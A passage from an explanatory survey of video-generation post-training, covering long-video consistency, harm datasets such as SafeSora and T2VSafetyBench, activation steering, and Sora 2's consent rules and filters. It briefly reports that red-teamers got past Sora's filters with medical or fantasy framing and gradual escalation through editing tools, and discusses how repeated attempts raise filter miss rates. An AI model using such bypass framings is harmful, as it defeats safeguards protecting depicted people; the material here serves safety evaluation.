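On VideoCrafter2, consistency improved, but the number of moving clips fell from 44 to 30 out of 150. On T2V-Turbo-v2, the number fell only from 95 to 93, so the loss of motion depends heavily on the generator. VSTAR, which produces one continuous video that the researchers cut into shots, scored highest on both consistency and motion but matched the prompts much less well. A reward for identity and motion therefore also needs to measure how well the video matches the prompt.

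Later work has tried to balance these goals during training. *EvoID* combines automatic measurements with a multimodal model's overall judgement, and changes the emphasis as training proceeds. In *Vera* (2026), a small version of VACE had the smoothest motion but preserved faces much less well than Vera did. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off, because motion can also be smooth when there is very little of it.

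### How errors accumulate

Many generators produce only about five seconds at a time. To make a longer video, a program uses the last frame or frames of one clip as the starting point for the next, as in VADER's V-JEPA experiment. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Video Infinity*, distinguish two kinds of error. The first occurs within a clip, where small mistakes in the predicted velocity add up over the denoising steps. The clip may look fine, but its last frame is slightly wrong. The second occurs when the next clip starts from that flawed frame. The generator saw only clean frames in training, so its predictions get worse. The two errors reinforce each other until colours shift, details blur and motion breaks down.

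A simple illustration shows how small risks add up. If each of 12 five-second segments independently preserves identity with probability 0.95, the chance that all 12 do so is

$$0.95^{12}\approx 0.54$$

A 90% chance over the whole minute would require a chance of about 99.1% for each segment. Real segments are not independent, because a segment that starts from a damaged face is more likely to fail.

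### Training on the generator's own errors

Stable Video Infinity (SVI) teaches a generator to correct its mistakes instead of continuing from them:

1. Take a clean clip and its starting picture, and add errors that the generator made earlier in training. Some inputs stay clean, so that the generator keeps its original ability.
2. Let the generator predict the velocity, and jump to the implied finished clip in one step.
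3. Subtract the clean clip from this prediction. The difference is a new error, which goes into a store for later use.
4. Adjust the weights so that the predicted velocity leads back to the clean clip.

In the notation of Flow-DPO, with $I$ for the starting picture and $e$ for the added errors, the loss is approximately

$$\left\|\,v_\theta\big(\tilde z_t,\;I+e_{\text{img}},\;t\big)-(\epsilon-z)\,\right\|^2,\qquad \tilde z_t=(1-t)(z+e_{\text{vid}})+t\epsilon$$

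The input contains errors, but the target uses the clean clip $z$. The full method occasionally adds errors to the noise as well. Training changes only LoRA weights and needs 300 to 6,000 short videos, with no preference labels or reward model.

The main tests used videos of 50 and 250 seconds, each with a single prompt and scene:

| Generator | Subject consistency, 50 s | Subject consistency, 250 s | Dynamic degree, 50 s | Dynamic degree, 250 s |
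|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| StreamingT2V | 84.8 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 85.7 |
| FramePack | 93.1 | 79.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| SVI | 98.1 | 97.5 | 17.6 | 21.4 |

SVI's consistency barely fell over the extra 200 seconds. In a short ablation run, training without the errors in the starting picture reduced subject consistency from 94.7 to 73.8, which supports the explanation. However, most of SVI's videos had little motion. The dynamic-degree scores at 250 seconds are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that each method was tested on 14 videos and that only three of SVI's moved enough to count as dynamic. StreamingT2V scored high on motion, but *Stable Video Infinity* attributes unusually high motion in this test to uncontrolled degradation.

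A separate version of SVI handles scene changes. At 250 seconds it scored 70.9 for subject consistency, against 67.9 for Wan2.1. These low scores are hard to interpret, since a cut to a new view changes the picture even when the character stays the same. The longest of the main tests was a 300-second video of a person talking, short of the infinite length the paper claims.

### Training on whole scenes

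Films avoid very long shots by cutting, which creates a different consistency problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context Tuning for Video Generation*, trained a three-billion-parameter generator on about 500,000 scenes averaging five shots each, plus a million single-shot videos split into segments. One prompt describes the characters, setting and story, and each shot also has its own prompt. The transformer processes up to nine shots together, so it can learn that the woman in a close-up should look the same in the next wide shot.

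Each shot has its own noise level during training, so a finished shot with little noise can guide a new one. If the finished shot has no noise, the generator reproduces and amplifies its faults. More noise hides those faults but also removes detail that should carry over. Guo and colleagues use levels from 100 to 500 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, because only the overall structure remains at 900. Users can also choose which earlier shots guide the new one. When a character returns after a long absence, the character's first appearance is a better guide than the most recent shot.

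The longest example has about 20 shots and lasts three minutes. In a user study that prioritised consistency across shots, the method received an average ranking of 3.79 out of 4, compared with 2.50 for the best of three alternatives. The method scored slightly lower than that alternative on VBench's consistency measures, at 95.65 to 96.57, but VBench scores individual shots, so it can't detect whether a character changes at a cut.

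### When the characters are right but the story is wrong

A reward for identity would not measure whether a video shows the events the user asked for. Suppose the prompt describes a woman who pours a glass of water and hands it to a boy, who drinks it. The generator may keep both faces consistent but leave out the handover, show the events in the wrong order, or merge two of them, so that the glass fills while the boy is already drinking from it.

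*Is Your World Simulator a Good Story Presenter?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called StoryEval to measure such failures. It has 423 prompts, each with two to four successive events that fit into about ten seconds. GPT-4o first describes key frames from the video, then marks each event as completed or not. If a different person or object takes over in a later event, that event doesn't count. The marking is done three times, and an event passes only if it is marked as completed every time. The score is the share of events that pass. In one prompt, a man dribbles a basketball and then throws it. Kling 1.5, Hailuo and Pika 1.5 all showed the dribbling but not the throw, so each scored 50%.

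Requiring three positive answers helps because GPT-4o gives too many positive answers when a video is unclear. Scores under this rule differed from human scores by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.14 when the program averaged the three answers. Wang and colleagues had already removed prompts on which GPT-4o agreed poorly with people, so the agreement looks better than it would on arbitrary prompts. Marking events one by one is also better suited to finding missing events than to checking their order.

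Kling 1.5 scored highest of the 11 models at 40.1%, followed by Hailuo at 35.1%. The best open model, Vchitect-2.0, reached 21.7%. On the 100 hardest prompts, Kling completed only 16.4% of the events.

Wang and colleagues suggest that showing fewer events may help a model look consistent. For example, among eight models, Open-Sora-Plan ranked fourth on VBench's temporal measures but last on StoryEval, while Vchitect-2.0 ranked seventh on the VBench measures but second on StoryEval. These examples don't establish a general trade-off, because the two rankings have a positive correlation of 0.43 across all eight models.

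These scores predate Sora 2, Veo 3 and Seedance 2.0, so they don't indicate how well current models complete events. *MBench* is more recent, but it tests whether people and objects keep their appearance, including after they leave the view and return, so a model could do well on it and still omit an event such as a throw.

### What a reward for a minute of video should score

Clip-level rewards are the easiest to build. A program could score each of the 12 segments of a one-minute video with a model such as VideoReward, which was trained on clips of similar length, and average the scores. A low score would show which segment needs correcting. But shuffling the segments would not change the average, just as shuffling frames does not change an averaged image reward. The average also understates isolated failures. If 11 segments score 0.9 for identity and one with swapped faces scores 0.1,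 the average is still 0.83. Using the lowest score instead would reveal the swap, but one mistaken score could then determine the reward.

A shot-level reward could compare each person with their photograph and with their earlier appearances. It could require the same face and coat after a cut while allowing a new background and camera angle. DenseDPO's results suggest that judging parts of a video separately preserves information that a single label for the whole video loses. However, a video can still leave out part of the story even if every shot is correct.

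A whole-story reward could check that every requested event happens, in the right order and to the right people. Training with it would take a lot of compute, because a one-minute video at 16 frames a second has 960 frames, about 29 times as many as Identity-GRPO's training videos. GRPO's credit assignment problem would also get worse, because a single score would have to cover all the segments.

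Li and colleagues' survey of post-training lists scalable reward design and consistency over long videos as open challenges. The most promising approach is probably to combine rewards that judge motion in clips, identity in shots, and events across the whole video. Their weights would matter, because a generator could leave out events if rewarded mainly for consistency, or rush through them if rewarded mainly for completing them.

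## SafeSora: training a video model against harm

The rewards for motion, physics and identity measure how well a video is made, but a well-made video can still show something harmful. VideoReward and HPSv2 were trained on little harmful material. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately collected human judgements of harmful videos for *SafeSora*, a dataset from Peking University for training video generators to be both useful and safe. Despite its name, SafeSora is not an OpenAI product.

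### Separate judgements of help and harm

SafeSora has 14,711 prompts, 57,333 videos and 51,691 comparisons between two videos for the same prompt. About 45% of the prompts came from users of video generators, mostly through Discord channels, and the researchers wrote the rest. GPT-4 classified 48.6% of all prompts as likely to lead to harmful videos. The videos came from five generators, including Pika and VideoCrafter2.

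A team of 28 full-time annotators compared the videos. For helpfulness, they considered four dimensions before giving an overall preference:

- Instruction following: whether the video shows the requested objects, actions and style.
- Correctness: whether movement obeys physical law and bodies are complete.
- Informativeness: whether things move and interact, instead of the camera panning across a still scene.
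- Aesthetics: which video looks better.

Overall preference correlated most strongly with instruction following (0.85). Informativeness correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the other three criteria. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because the generators of the time did worse on more complex scenes, which is consistent with the conflict between motion and visual quality in DenseDPO's experiments.

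For harmlessness, the annotators checked both videos in a pair against 12 harm categories and then chose the safer one. The categories are adult sexual content, animal abuse, child abuse, crime, debated social issues, drugs and weapons, insulting or hateful behaviour, violence and gore, racial discrimination, other discrimination, terrorism and organised crime, and any other harm. They gave 23.7% of the videos at least one harm label.

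Annotators judged each video together with its prompt. A video of a man holding a syringe could show a doctor, but if the prompt asked for a man injecting drugs, the same video depicts drug abuse. Judging the two together matches how a generator receives requests, but the prompt no longer accompanies the video once someone shares it.

On the risky prompts, the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences conflicted in 53.4% of cases. Two unrelated judgements would also conflict about half the time, so the figure is better evidence that helpfulness barely predicts harmlessness on such prompts, which is reason enough to collect the judgements separately. It is weaker evidence for Dai and colleagues' conclusion that the two goals oppose each other.

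### From labels to a fine-tuned generator

Dai and colleagues first used the labels to train a moderation model, which classifies a video as harmful or safe in the context of its prompt. It processes eight frames together, and its labels matched people's 82.9% of the time. Always answering "safe" would be right for 76% of the whole dataset, but they trained the model only on data from risky prompts, where harmful videos were much more common. On a test set of that kind, 82.9% is far better than guessing.

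The team also gave four open generators 300 prompts written to provoke the 12 kinds of harm. The generators readily attempted them, and when a result was harmless, it was usually because the generator had failed to follow the prompt.

Two further models score videos. The reward model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons and the cost model on the harmlessness comparisons, both with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model's scores matched the annotators' choices in 65.3% of cases, and the cost model's in 72.4%. Among the four open generators, VideoCrafter2 was more helpful but less harmless and ModelScopeT2V was the reverse, a difference that a single preference score would have hidden.

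The fine-tuning experiment used both models:

1. A language model rewrites each prompt, adding detail and reducing harmful content.
2. VideoCrafter2 makes several videos from the rewritten prompt, each from different noise.
3. A program ranks them by a weighted sum of the reward and cost models' scores and keeps the best.
4. VideoCrafter2 trains on those videos, paired with the original prompts.

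The tuned generator's helpfulness scores rose clearly, but its harmlessness scores barely moved. Dai and colleagues point out that a chatbot can decline a request and explain why, but a video generator has to produce a video, and no particular video counts as a refusal. The selection step adds another problem because, if every candidate for a harmful prompt is harmful, the program still keeps the best of them and the generator learns to imitate it.

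### A limit on harm instead of a price

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can pay for any amount of harm. The alternative is to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. In the notation for reward fine-tuning, with $h(c,x)$ for the harm score of video $x$ and $d$ for the limit, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[h(c,x)\big]\le d$$

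where both averages run over the training prompts and the generator's own videos. The KL penalty can stay in place as before. Dai and colleagues did not train with this objective, but their reward and cost models supply its two parts.

Suppose a user asks for a video of a chase through a crowded market. Clip A is thrilling but lingers on a gruesome injury. Clip B is plainer, and nobody gets hurt.

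| | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness minus harm | Within a harm limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 8 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Clip B | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

Clip A has the higher sum. Multiplying harm by 1.3 would reverse the ranking, but an equally gruesome clip with a helpfulness of 10 would still outscore clip B, 3.5 to 2. Limiting each clip's harm to 1 rejects both gruesome clips, however helpful they are.

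To train with a limit on average harm, a program can maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c,x)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[h(c,x)]-d\big)$$

and adjust $\lambda$ as it goes. It raises $\lambda$ while the average harm is above $d$ and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average is under $d$. At any given moment this is again a weighted sum, but the limit determines the weight. The developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, instead of how much helpfulness makes up for one unit of harm.

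That decision requires a harm score with a fixed meaning. A cost model trained only on comparisons doesn't provide one, because its zero point is as arbitrary as VideoReward's. A developer could use SafeSora's harm labels to fix the scale, for example by setting the limit at a score where annotators rarely marked videos as harmful.

### What an average permits

The constrained objective limits average harm, so individual clips can still exceed the limit. A generator that makes clips like A one time in five and clips like B otherwise has an average harm of exactly 1, which satisfies the constraint. Since clip A is more helpful, training favors making clips like it as often as the limit allows.

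Rare but severe harm is a more serious problem. If one video in 1,000 has a harm score of 1,000 and the rest score zero, the average is again 1. At that rate, a service that makes a million videos a day would produce about 1,000 severely harmful ones.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly half of SafeSora's prompts are risky. If all the harm comes from them, an overall average of 1 means an average of about 2 on the risky prompts. If only 1% of the prompts were risky, the same overall average would allow an average of 100 on those prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training set therefore allows more harm on the risky ones, even if the overall limit stays the same.

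A tighter constraint would limit how often harm exceeds a serious level $h_{\max}$:

$$P\big(h(c,x)>h_{\max}\big)\le\alpha$$

A developer could apply this to the risky prompts alone and set a separate limit for each category. With a single cost score, a drop in videos about debated social issues could offset a rise in videos of child abuse. Ruling out rare failures also takes many test videos. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one video in 1,000 is severely harmful, a developer needs about 3,000 test videos with no failures, and the test has to recognise every failure.

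### Testing with T2VSafetyBench

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such tests. It covers 12 aspects of risk, drawn from the usage policies of AI companies and a survey of safety practitioners: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, illegal activities, disturbing content, misinformation, copyright and trademark infringement, and temporal risk. SafeSora has no separate categories for misinformation, copyright or the use of a public figure's likeness.

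The benchmark has 4,400 prompts. The researchers took 2,325 from a public collection of real users' requests, using a text classifier to find likely candidates and then checking them by hand. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, which people screened and edited, and automated attack methods produced the remaining 845.

GPT-4 also judges the videos, using one frame per second, the original prompt and a definition of the risk. A video counts as unsafe if its score is above 50%. To check these judgements, 60 volunteers watched the full videos, with at least three people assessing each one. The correlation between GPT-4 and the volunteers was above 0.8 for eight of the 12 aspects. It was lowest for disturbing content (0.60) and illegal activities (0.68). The low correlation for disturbing content may be because GPT-4 often misses what people find frightening when there is no gore. Judgements can also differ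 consistently even when the correlation is fairly high. On political sensitivity, where it was 0.71, GPT-4 marked 70% of Stable Video Diffusion's videos as unsafe and the volunteers only 50%.

The volunteers' average unsafe rates for 11 generators ranged from 24% to 59%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe 2024 generators with the safeguards of that time.

Miao and colleagues also report a trade-off between usability and safety. Pika was better than its early competitors at showing continuous action and change, and the volunteers found temporal risk in 91% of the videos it made for that aspect. The rates for Gen2, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora 1.1 were below 5%, because they could rarely depict the sequence. The overall scores fit a trade-off less well. Vidu was also good at continuous action and had a temporal-risk rate of 74%, but its average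 unsafe rate across all aspects was 34%, compared with 52% for the weaker Open-Sora 1.1. A more capable generator can produce more kinds of harm, but safeguards also affect how much harm appears. A low unsafe rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the generator can also follow harmless prompts of similar difficulty.

More recently, *Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open generators, including versions of CogVideoX, LTX-Video and Wan. An automatic classifier rated 51% of their videos safe on prompts from SafeSora and 25% on prompts from SafeWatch-Bench, another safety benchmark. These figures show that popular open generators still produce a lot of harmful video when nothing prevents it. They don't show whether generators have become safer since 2024, because the prompts and judges differ from those in T2VSafetyBench.

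### When the order of frames carries the meaning

Miao and colleagues describe three forms of temporal risk. An action can be harmful even if each moment looks innocent, one object can gradually turn into another, or text shown piece by piece can form a harmful message.

For example, a household might forbid taking a biscuit from the jar before dinner. One clip shows a hand lifting a biscuit out of the jar, and a second plays the same clip in reverse, so the hand puts the biscuit back. Only the first clip breaks the rule, even though both contain the same frames.

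Suppose a filter gives each frame a score $f(x_i)$ for how likely it is to show someone taking a biscuit, and blocks the clip if the highest score is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_i f(x_i)>\tau$$

Like an averaged image reward, this score doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the filter blocks both clips or neither. Lowering the threshold enough to block the theft would also block clips of people putting biscuits back, and lowering it further would eventually block most pictures of jars.

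A filter needs to judge the frames together and in order. GPT-4 can do this in T2VSafetyBench because it receives all the sampled frames at once, and its judgments correlated most strongly with the volunteers' for temporal risk, at 0.89. But sampling one frame per second may miss the moment when the biscuit changes place. Miao and colleagues considered this rate sufficient because generators then changed the picture only gradually, a reason that weakens as generators get better at fast movement.

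The cost model in a constrained objective can also be insensitive to the order of the frames. GPT-4o agreed well with SafeSora's annotators on harm labels, and Dai and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the labels could be decided from a single frame. A cost model trained on such labels would have few examples in which the harm depends on the order of the frames.

### Constraints in the weights

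A developer can put a constraint in the generator's weights, in the denoising process, or in filters around the generator. Changing the weights has the advantage that the constraint stays with the model when the developer publishes it. But reward fine-tuning makes harmful videos rarer without ruling them out. With $\lambda$ as the weight on harm, the exact solution of the fine-tuning objective becomes

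$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)-\lambda h(c,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential is never zero, so any harmful video that the reference model can make remains possible. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, a video with a harm score of 5 becomes about 150 times rarer than a harmless video that is equally helpful and was equally likely under the reference model.

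Concept removal aims to rule out a particular thing altogether. Kundu and colleagues compare their own method with two removal methods, both of which work on images. For video, T2VSafetyBench offers indirect evidence. Gen2's videos for the gore prompts contained no blood, and Pika's videos for the trademark prompts mostly lacked the marks. Miao and colleagues suspect that training caused both, though they could only infer this from the videos. Despite the missing blood, the volunteers still found violence in 55% of Gen2's videos for the violence prompts. Because all the benchmark's prompts are malicious, it doesn't test whether a generator that never shows blood would also fail at harmless requests, such as illustrating a blood donation.

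Li and colleagues conclude in their survey that video generation still lacks a strong body of work on safety post-training. Many existing methods detect risky requests or guide generation without further training, and only a few adapt the generator itself. Newer work hasn't changed this much. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses GRPO to train image generators against harm, with a reward based on a safety direction in CLIP's internal representation. Kundu and colleagues' method is for video but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

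### Filters around the generator

A filter can handle refusal by blocking a request or a finished video and showing the user a message instead. A developer can also update it without retraining the generator. But a prompt filter does not check the video itself, and an output filter acts only after the system has used the computation needed to generate the video.

The generators in T2VSafetyBench allow a rough comparison, since they had different filters:

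| Generator | Filter | Unsafe for pornography prompts | Unsafe for violence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.1 | None | 49.8% | 95.2% |
| Pika | Prompts | 30.4% | 65.6% |
| Gen2 | Finished videos | 0.9% | 55.2% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Both | 1.6% | 56.2% |

The figures are based on the volunteers' judgements. The generators also differ in other ways, so the filters may not explain all the difference. Still, checking the finished video seems to matter most for explicit imagery. The same products let through more than half of the violent videos, probably because their filters targeted sexual content.

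### Steering during denoising

The method in *Pulling The REINS*, called REINS, works inside the generator while it makes the video. It uses the transformer's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A developer prepares it once for each generator:

1. The generator makes videos from risky prompts, and a safety classifier labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. For every layer, the program averages the hidden states from the early denoising steps, which gives one list of numbers per video.
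3. It finds the direction $\delta$ that best separates the safe videos from the unsafe ones.
4. It tries this direction at several layers and keeps the layer that makes the most videos safe without changing visual and motion quality by more than a set amount.

Kundu and colleagues find the direction with a method called supervised principal component analysis. With only two labels, their formula reduces to the difference between the averages of the two groups, scaled to a length of one:

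$$\delta=\frac{\mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}}{\left\|\mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\right\|}$$

During the first half of the denoising steps, the program adds $s\,\delta$ to the hidden state $u$ of every token at the chosen layer, where $s$ sets the strength. It then rescales the result to prevent distorted colours. At this early stage, the output can still change to a related but harmless scene, which is one answer to SafeSora's problem of what a generator should produce when it can't refuse.

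The choice of layer reverses the constrained objective by maximising safety while limiting the loss of quality. The limit is necessary because steering at late layers reached a 100% safety rate by making the videos collapse. The best layers were about halfway through the network.

The table shows the share of videos that the classifier labeled safe. The last column shows how often VideoReward rated the steered video higher than the original for visual quality on SafeSora's prompts, where 50% means no difference.

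| Generator | SafeSora, before | SafeSora, after | SafeWatch-Bench, before | SafeWatch-Bench, after | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56% | 92% | 29% | 54% | 62.0% |
| Wan2.1, 1.3B | 52% | 72% | 24% | 44% | 51.5% |
| LTX-Video | 75% | 99% | 46% | 74% | 62.5% |
| LTX-Video, from an image | 50% | 77% | 6% | 58% | 12.0% |
| Wan2.2, 5B, from an image | 44% | 65% | 3% | 18% | 13.0% |
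| Average of all nine | 51% | 74% | 25% | 46% | 38.9% |

Steering made all nine generators safer, and a second classifier that was not used to find the steering direction showed the same pattern. But more than half of the steered videos on SafeWatch-Bench were still unsafe. Kundu and colleagues say that steering preserves quality, which is fair for some of the text-to-video models. For the three image-to-video generators, however, VideoReward rated the steered version's visual quality higher in only 12% to 20% of SafeSora comparisons.

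On Wan2.1, steering also did slightly better than a prompt filter developed for language models, with 72% of videos safe compared with 67%. The gap was wider on prompts designed to get past safeguards, with 79% safe compared with 61%. A developer can use both methods, since a filter can still check the prompt and the finished video.

REINS applies the same push to every request, whereas a filter leaves the videos it approves unchanged, so the effect of REINS on harmless prompts matters a great deal. The quality scores don't measure this effect, because the prompts came from safety benchmarks and covered their harm categories. A better test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a surgeon at work, a boxing match or a cook slicing beetroot, and compare videos made from the same noise with and without steering. It should also measure how well each video matches its prompt.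 Kundu and colleagues report VideoReward's scores for visual and motion quality but not for text alignment, the score that would reflect an unwanted change of subject.

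## Sora 2: consent and filters around a public video generator

Unlike REINS, most of the safeguards that OpenAI has described for Sora operated outside the video generator. They were rules about who could use Sora and whom it could depict, and filters that checked requests and finished videos. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with a social app in which people could put themselves and their friends into short videos. The app lasted almost seven months, long enough to compare the safeguards OpenAI described with what happened when people used the app.

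### From the first Sora to Sora 2

OpenAI published a system card for the first Sora in December 2024 and another when it released Sora 2. The first Sora was a tool for adults to make and edit clips, while Sora 2 was a social network for clips with sound and was open to teenagers.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 13, with stricter limits under 18 |
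| Uploaded photos of people | A subset of users only | Not accepted |
| Uploaded videos | Accepted, with limits on people | Not accepted, except to record one's own likeness |
| Real people in videos | Filters for harmful or misleading depictions | Blocked unless the person has opted in |
| Sound | None | Speech and effects, with transcripts checked |
| Visible watermark | On by default, but paying users could download without it | On all videos at launch |

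The biggest change concerned likeness, meaning a real person's recognisable face, body or voice. The first Sora used filters to detect depictions that might do harm, and a language model removed public figures' names from prompts. Sora 2 generally blocked depictions of real people unless they had consented. This rule is clearer, but enforcing it still depends on a filter recognising real people.

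### A request from start to finish

A user might ask Sora 2 for a video of herself and her brother skating on a frozen lake and arguing about the way home.

A user first needs an account, which at launch required an invitation. OpenAI didn't admit anyone under 13. The filters were stricter for users who might be under 18, and teenagers had tighter limits on how others could use their likeness. These age rules depend on knowing a user's age, and OpenAI listed age prediction among the features it was still working on.

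A different classifier estimates the age of the people depicted. In OpenAI's tests for the first Sora, it missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and mistook 36 of 1,370 realistic adults for children. It also flagged 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other fictitious pictures of children, which the rules allowed if they were not sexual. As a result, about one flag in five was wrong. OpenAI added that such models may underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, which would cause the system to wrongly restrict adults from those groups more often.

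Next, classifiers check the prompt and can block it before the generator starts. The first Sora also used lists of forbidden words and a customised GPT model that looked at text and uploads together. Outside testers, who made more than 15,000 generations with that version, found ways around these checks. Medical or fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections. Checking each request on its own is also a poor defence against gradual escalation. The testers took their most worrying video and developed it further with Sora's editing tools, reaching results that no single prompt had produced.

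The sister and brother then each need a character, which OpenAI originally called a cameo. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), a person makes a short video and audio recording in the app, which verifies their identity and captures their appearance and voice. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that the person has to follow a series of instructions during the check. This makes it harder to enrol someone else from a photograph. The brother decides who may use his character and can withdraw permission later. He can also see and delete any video he appears in, including drafts that his sister never posts. He therefore consents to a person using his likeness, and can review each scene only after the generator has made it.

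After Sora 2 generates a video, automated systems scan its frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. These systems include classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model that OpenAI trained on its content policies. The first Sora's child-safety classifiers examined two frames per second, and its election filter examined one. The Sora 2 system card does not say how many frames per second are examined.

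A transcript records the brother's words but not his voice, so a harmless sentence has the same transcript whether the voice is copied without consent or invented. Preventing voice imitation requires checking the audio itself or the request.

If the sister posts the video, stricter thresholds apply to the shared feed, which OpenAI intended to be suitable for teenagers whatever the viewer's age. The company also scanned comments, let users report videos and accounts, and employed human moderators to review cases of bullying. These measures applied only within the app. For videos that left it, OpenAI relied on provenance signals: signed metadata in the C2PA industry format, a moving watermark on downloads, and internal tools that let its staff check whether a video or recording came from its products.

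### How much the filters caught

To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to provoke harmful videos and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator. It then graded the results and checked how the production filters treated them. The card reports two measures:

$$\text{not\_unsafe}=\frac{\text{unsafe videos blocked}}{\text{all unsafe videos}},\qquad \text{not\_overrefuse}=\frac{\text{harmless videos allowed}}{\text{all harmless videos}}$$

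A filter that blocks everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so neither number is useful alone. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical count of the unsafe videos that would get through if users made one million harmful attempts in each category and the filters performed exactly as they did in the test.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed | Missed per million harmful attempts |
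|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 39,600 |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16,000 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3,000 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49,000 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 44,800 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 31,800 |

The real number could be lower, because the card describes these as checks on the finished video, and the prompt filter would stop some attempts earlier. It could also be higher, because people who want a forbidden video keep trying after a refusal. If each violent attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of getting through, a user who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, though, because a filter may block every version of the same idea, and a user can learn which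 wording works, as the testers of the first Sora did. OpenAI could interrupt this trial and error by penalising accounts that repeatedly broke the rules.

Stricter thresholds would reduce the misses but block more harmless videos, which are far more numerous. If 1% of one million requests were for prohibited violence, then at the rates in the table the filter would block 9,510 violent videos and miss 490. It would also block 29,700 harmless videos, about three quarters of all those blocked. This probably overstates how often the filter blocks harmless videos in ordinary use, since a request for a birthday cake is easier to clear than the borderline material in a safety test. Still, the tradeoff explains why a company would hesitate to tighten the filter to raise a 95% catch rate.

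For the first Sora, OpenAI reported that its filters stopped 97.25% of prohibited nudity at the prompt and 97.59% after all checks. The test used about 200 samples, so the output check caught roughly one more video. The figure for Sora 2 is slightly lower, but the two are not comparable because the prompts and the generator were different.

The categories in the system card's results matter more than the percentages because they leave out the subject of most public complaints about Sora 2. The only row about likeness concerns sexual content. The card reports no result for nonsexual videos that put a real person into an insulting, false or merely unwanted scene.

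### King and Cranston: two ways to fail

*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a 2025 post on a law journal's website, reports that the app reached one million downloads in less than five days. Within three weeks, realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. had spread across social media. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* describes clips of him stealing from a grocery shop, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Users also made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain. Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

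On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that Sora would no longer depict him. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same treatment. OpenAI's stated rule required permission to use a living person's likeness, while anyone could use a dead person's likeness until the estate objected.

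OpenAI's policy required the actor Bryan Cranston's permission from the start, yet some outputs reproduced his face and voice without it. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and on 20 October they published a joint statement with OpenAI and leading talent agencies. In the statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the company also agreed to work with the union and agencies on protections against unauthorised copies.

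A better classifier might have protected Cranston, because the rules already prohibited depicting him without his consent. The rules allowed videos of King, so a better classifier would not have helped him, and fixing his case required a decision about who may consent on behalf of the dead. Both corrections came after complaints from people with lawyers, a union or a famous name. A private person whose former partner had made a humiliating video of them would have had to find it first and then rely on the app's reporting button.

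### The demand for withdrawal

The non-profit Public Citizen wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 November 2025, asking the company to take Sora 2 off every public platform (*Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model*). It accused OpenAI of rushing out a product that was either inherently unsafe or lacking in necessary safeguards. Its press release lists political deepfakes, violations of likeness rights, missing protection for copyright holders and documented use of Sora 2 for harassment.

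Some of that harassment contained no nudity. In the same month, 404 Media reported that videos of women being strangled, made with Sora 2, were circulating on social media. A classifier trained to detect nudity or blood may miss such a clip, though a rule against violence should still cover it. But the sexual purpose, or the intention to frighten a particular woman, may be obvious only from the account that posts the clip and the accompanying message. OpenAI had acknowledged in its system card that some misuse depends on context that the model and its filters lack, and planned to deal with it through reports and human review.

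Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures only after an outcry from families and the actors' union. The company did not withdraw Sora 2. Days after the release, Altman had already announced that rights holders would be able to opt in to depictions, which the app had until then allowed by default. That was a substantial concession on permission, but it did little to address harassment.

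### Uploads on the user's word

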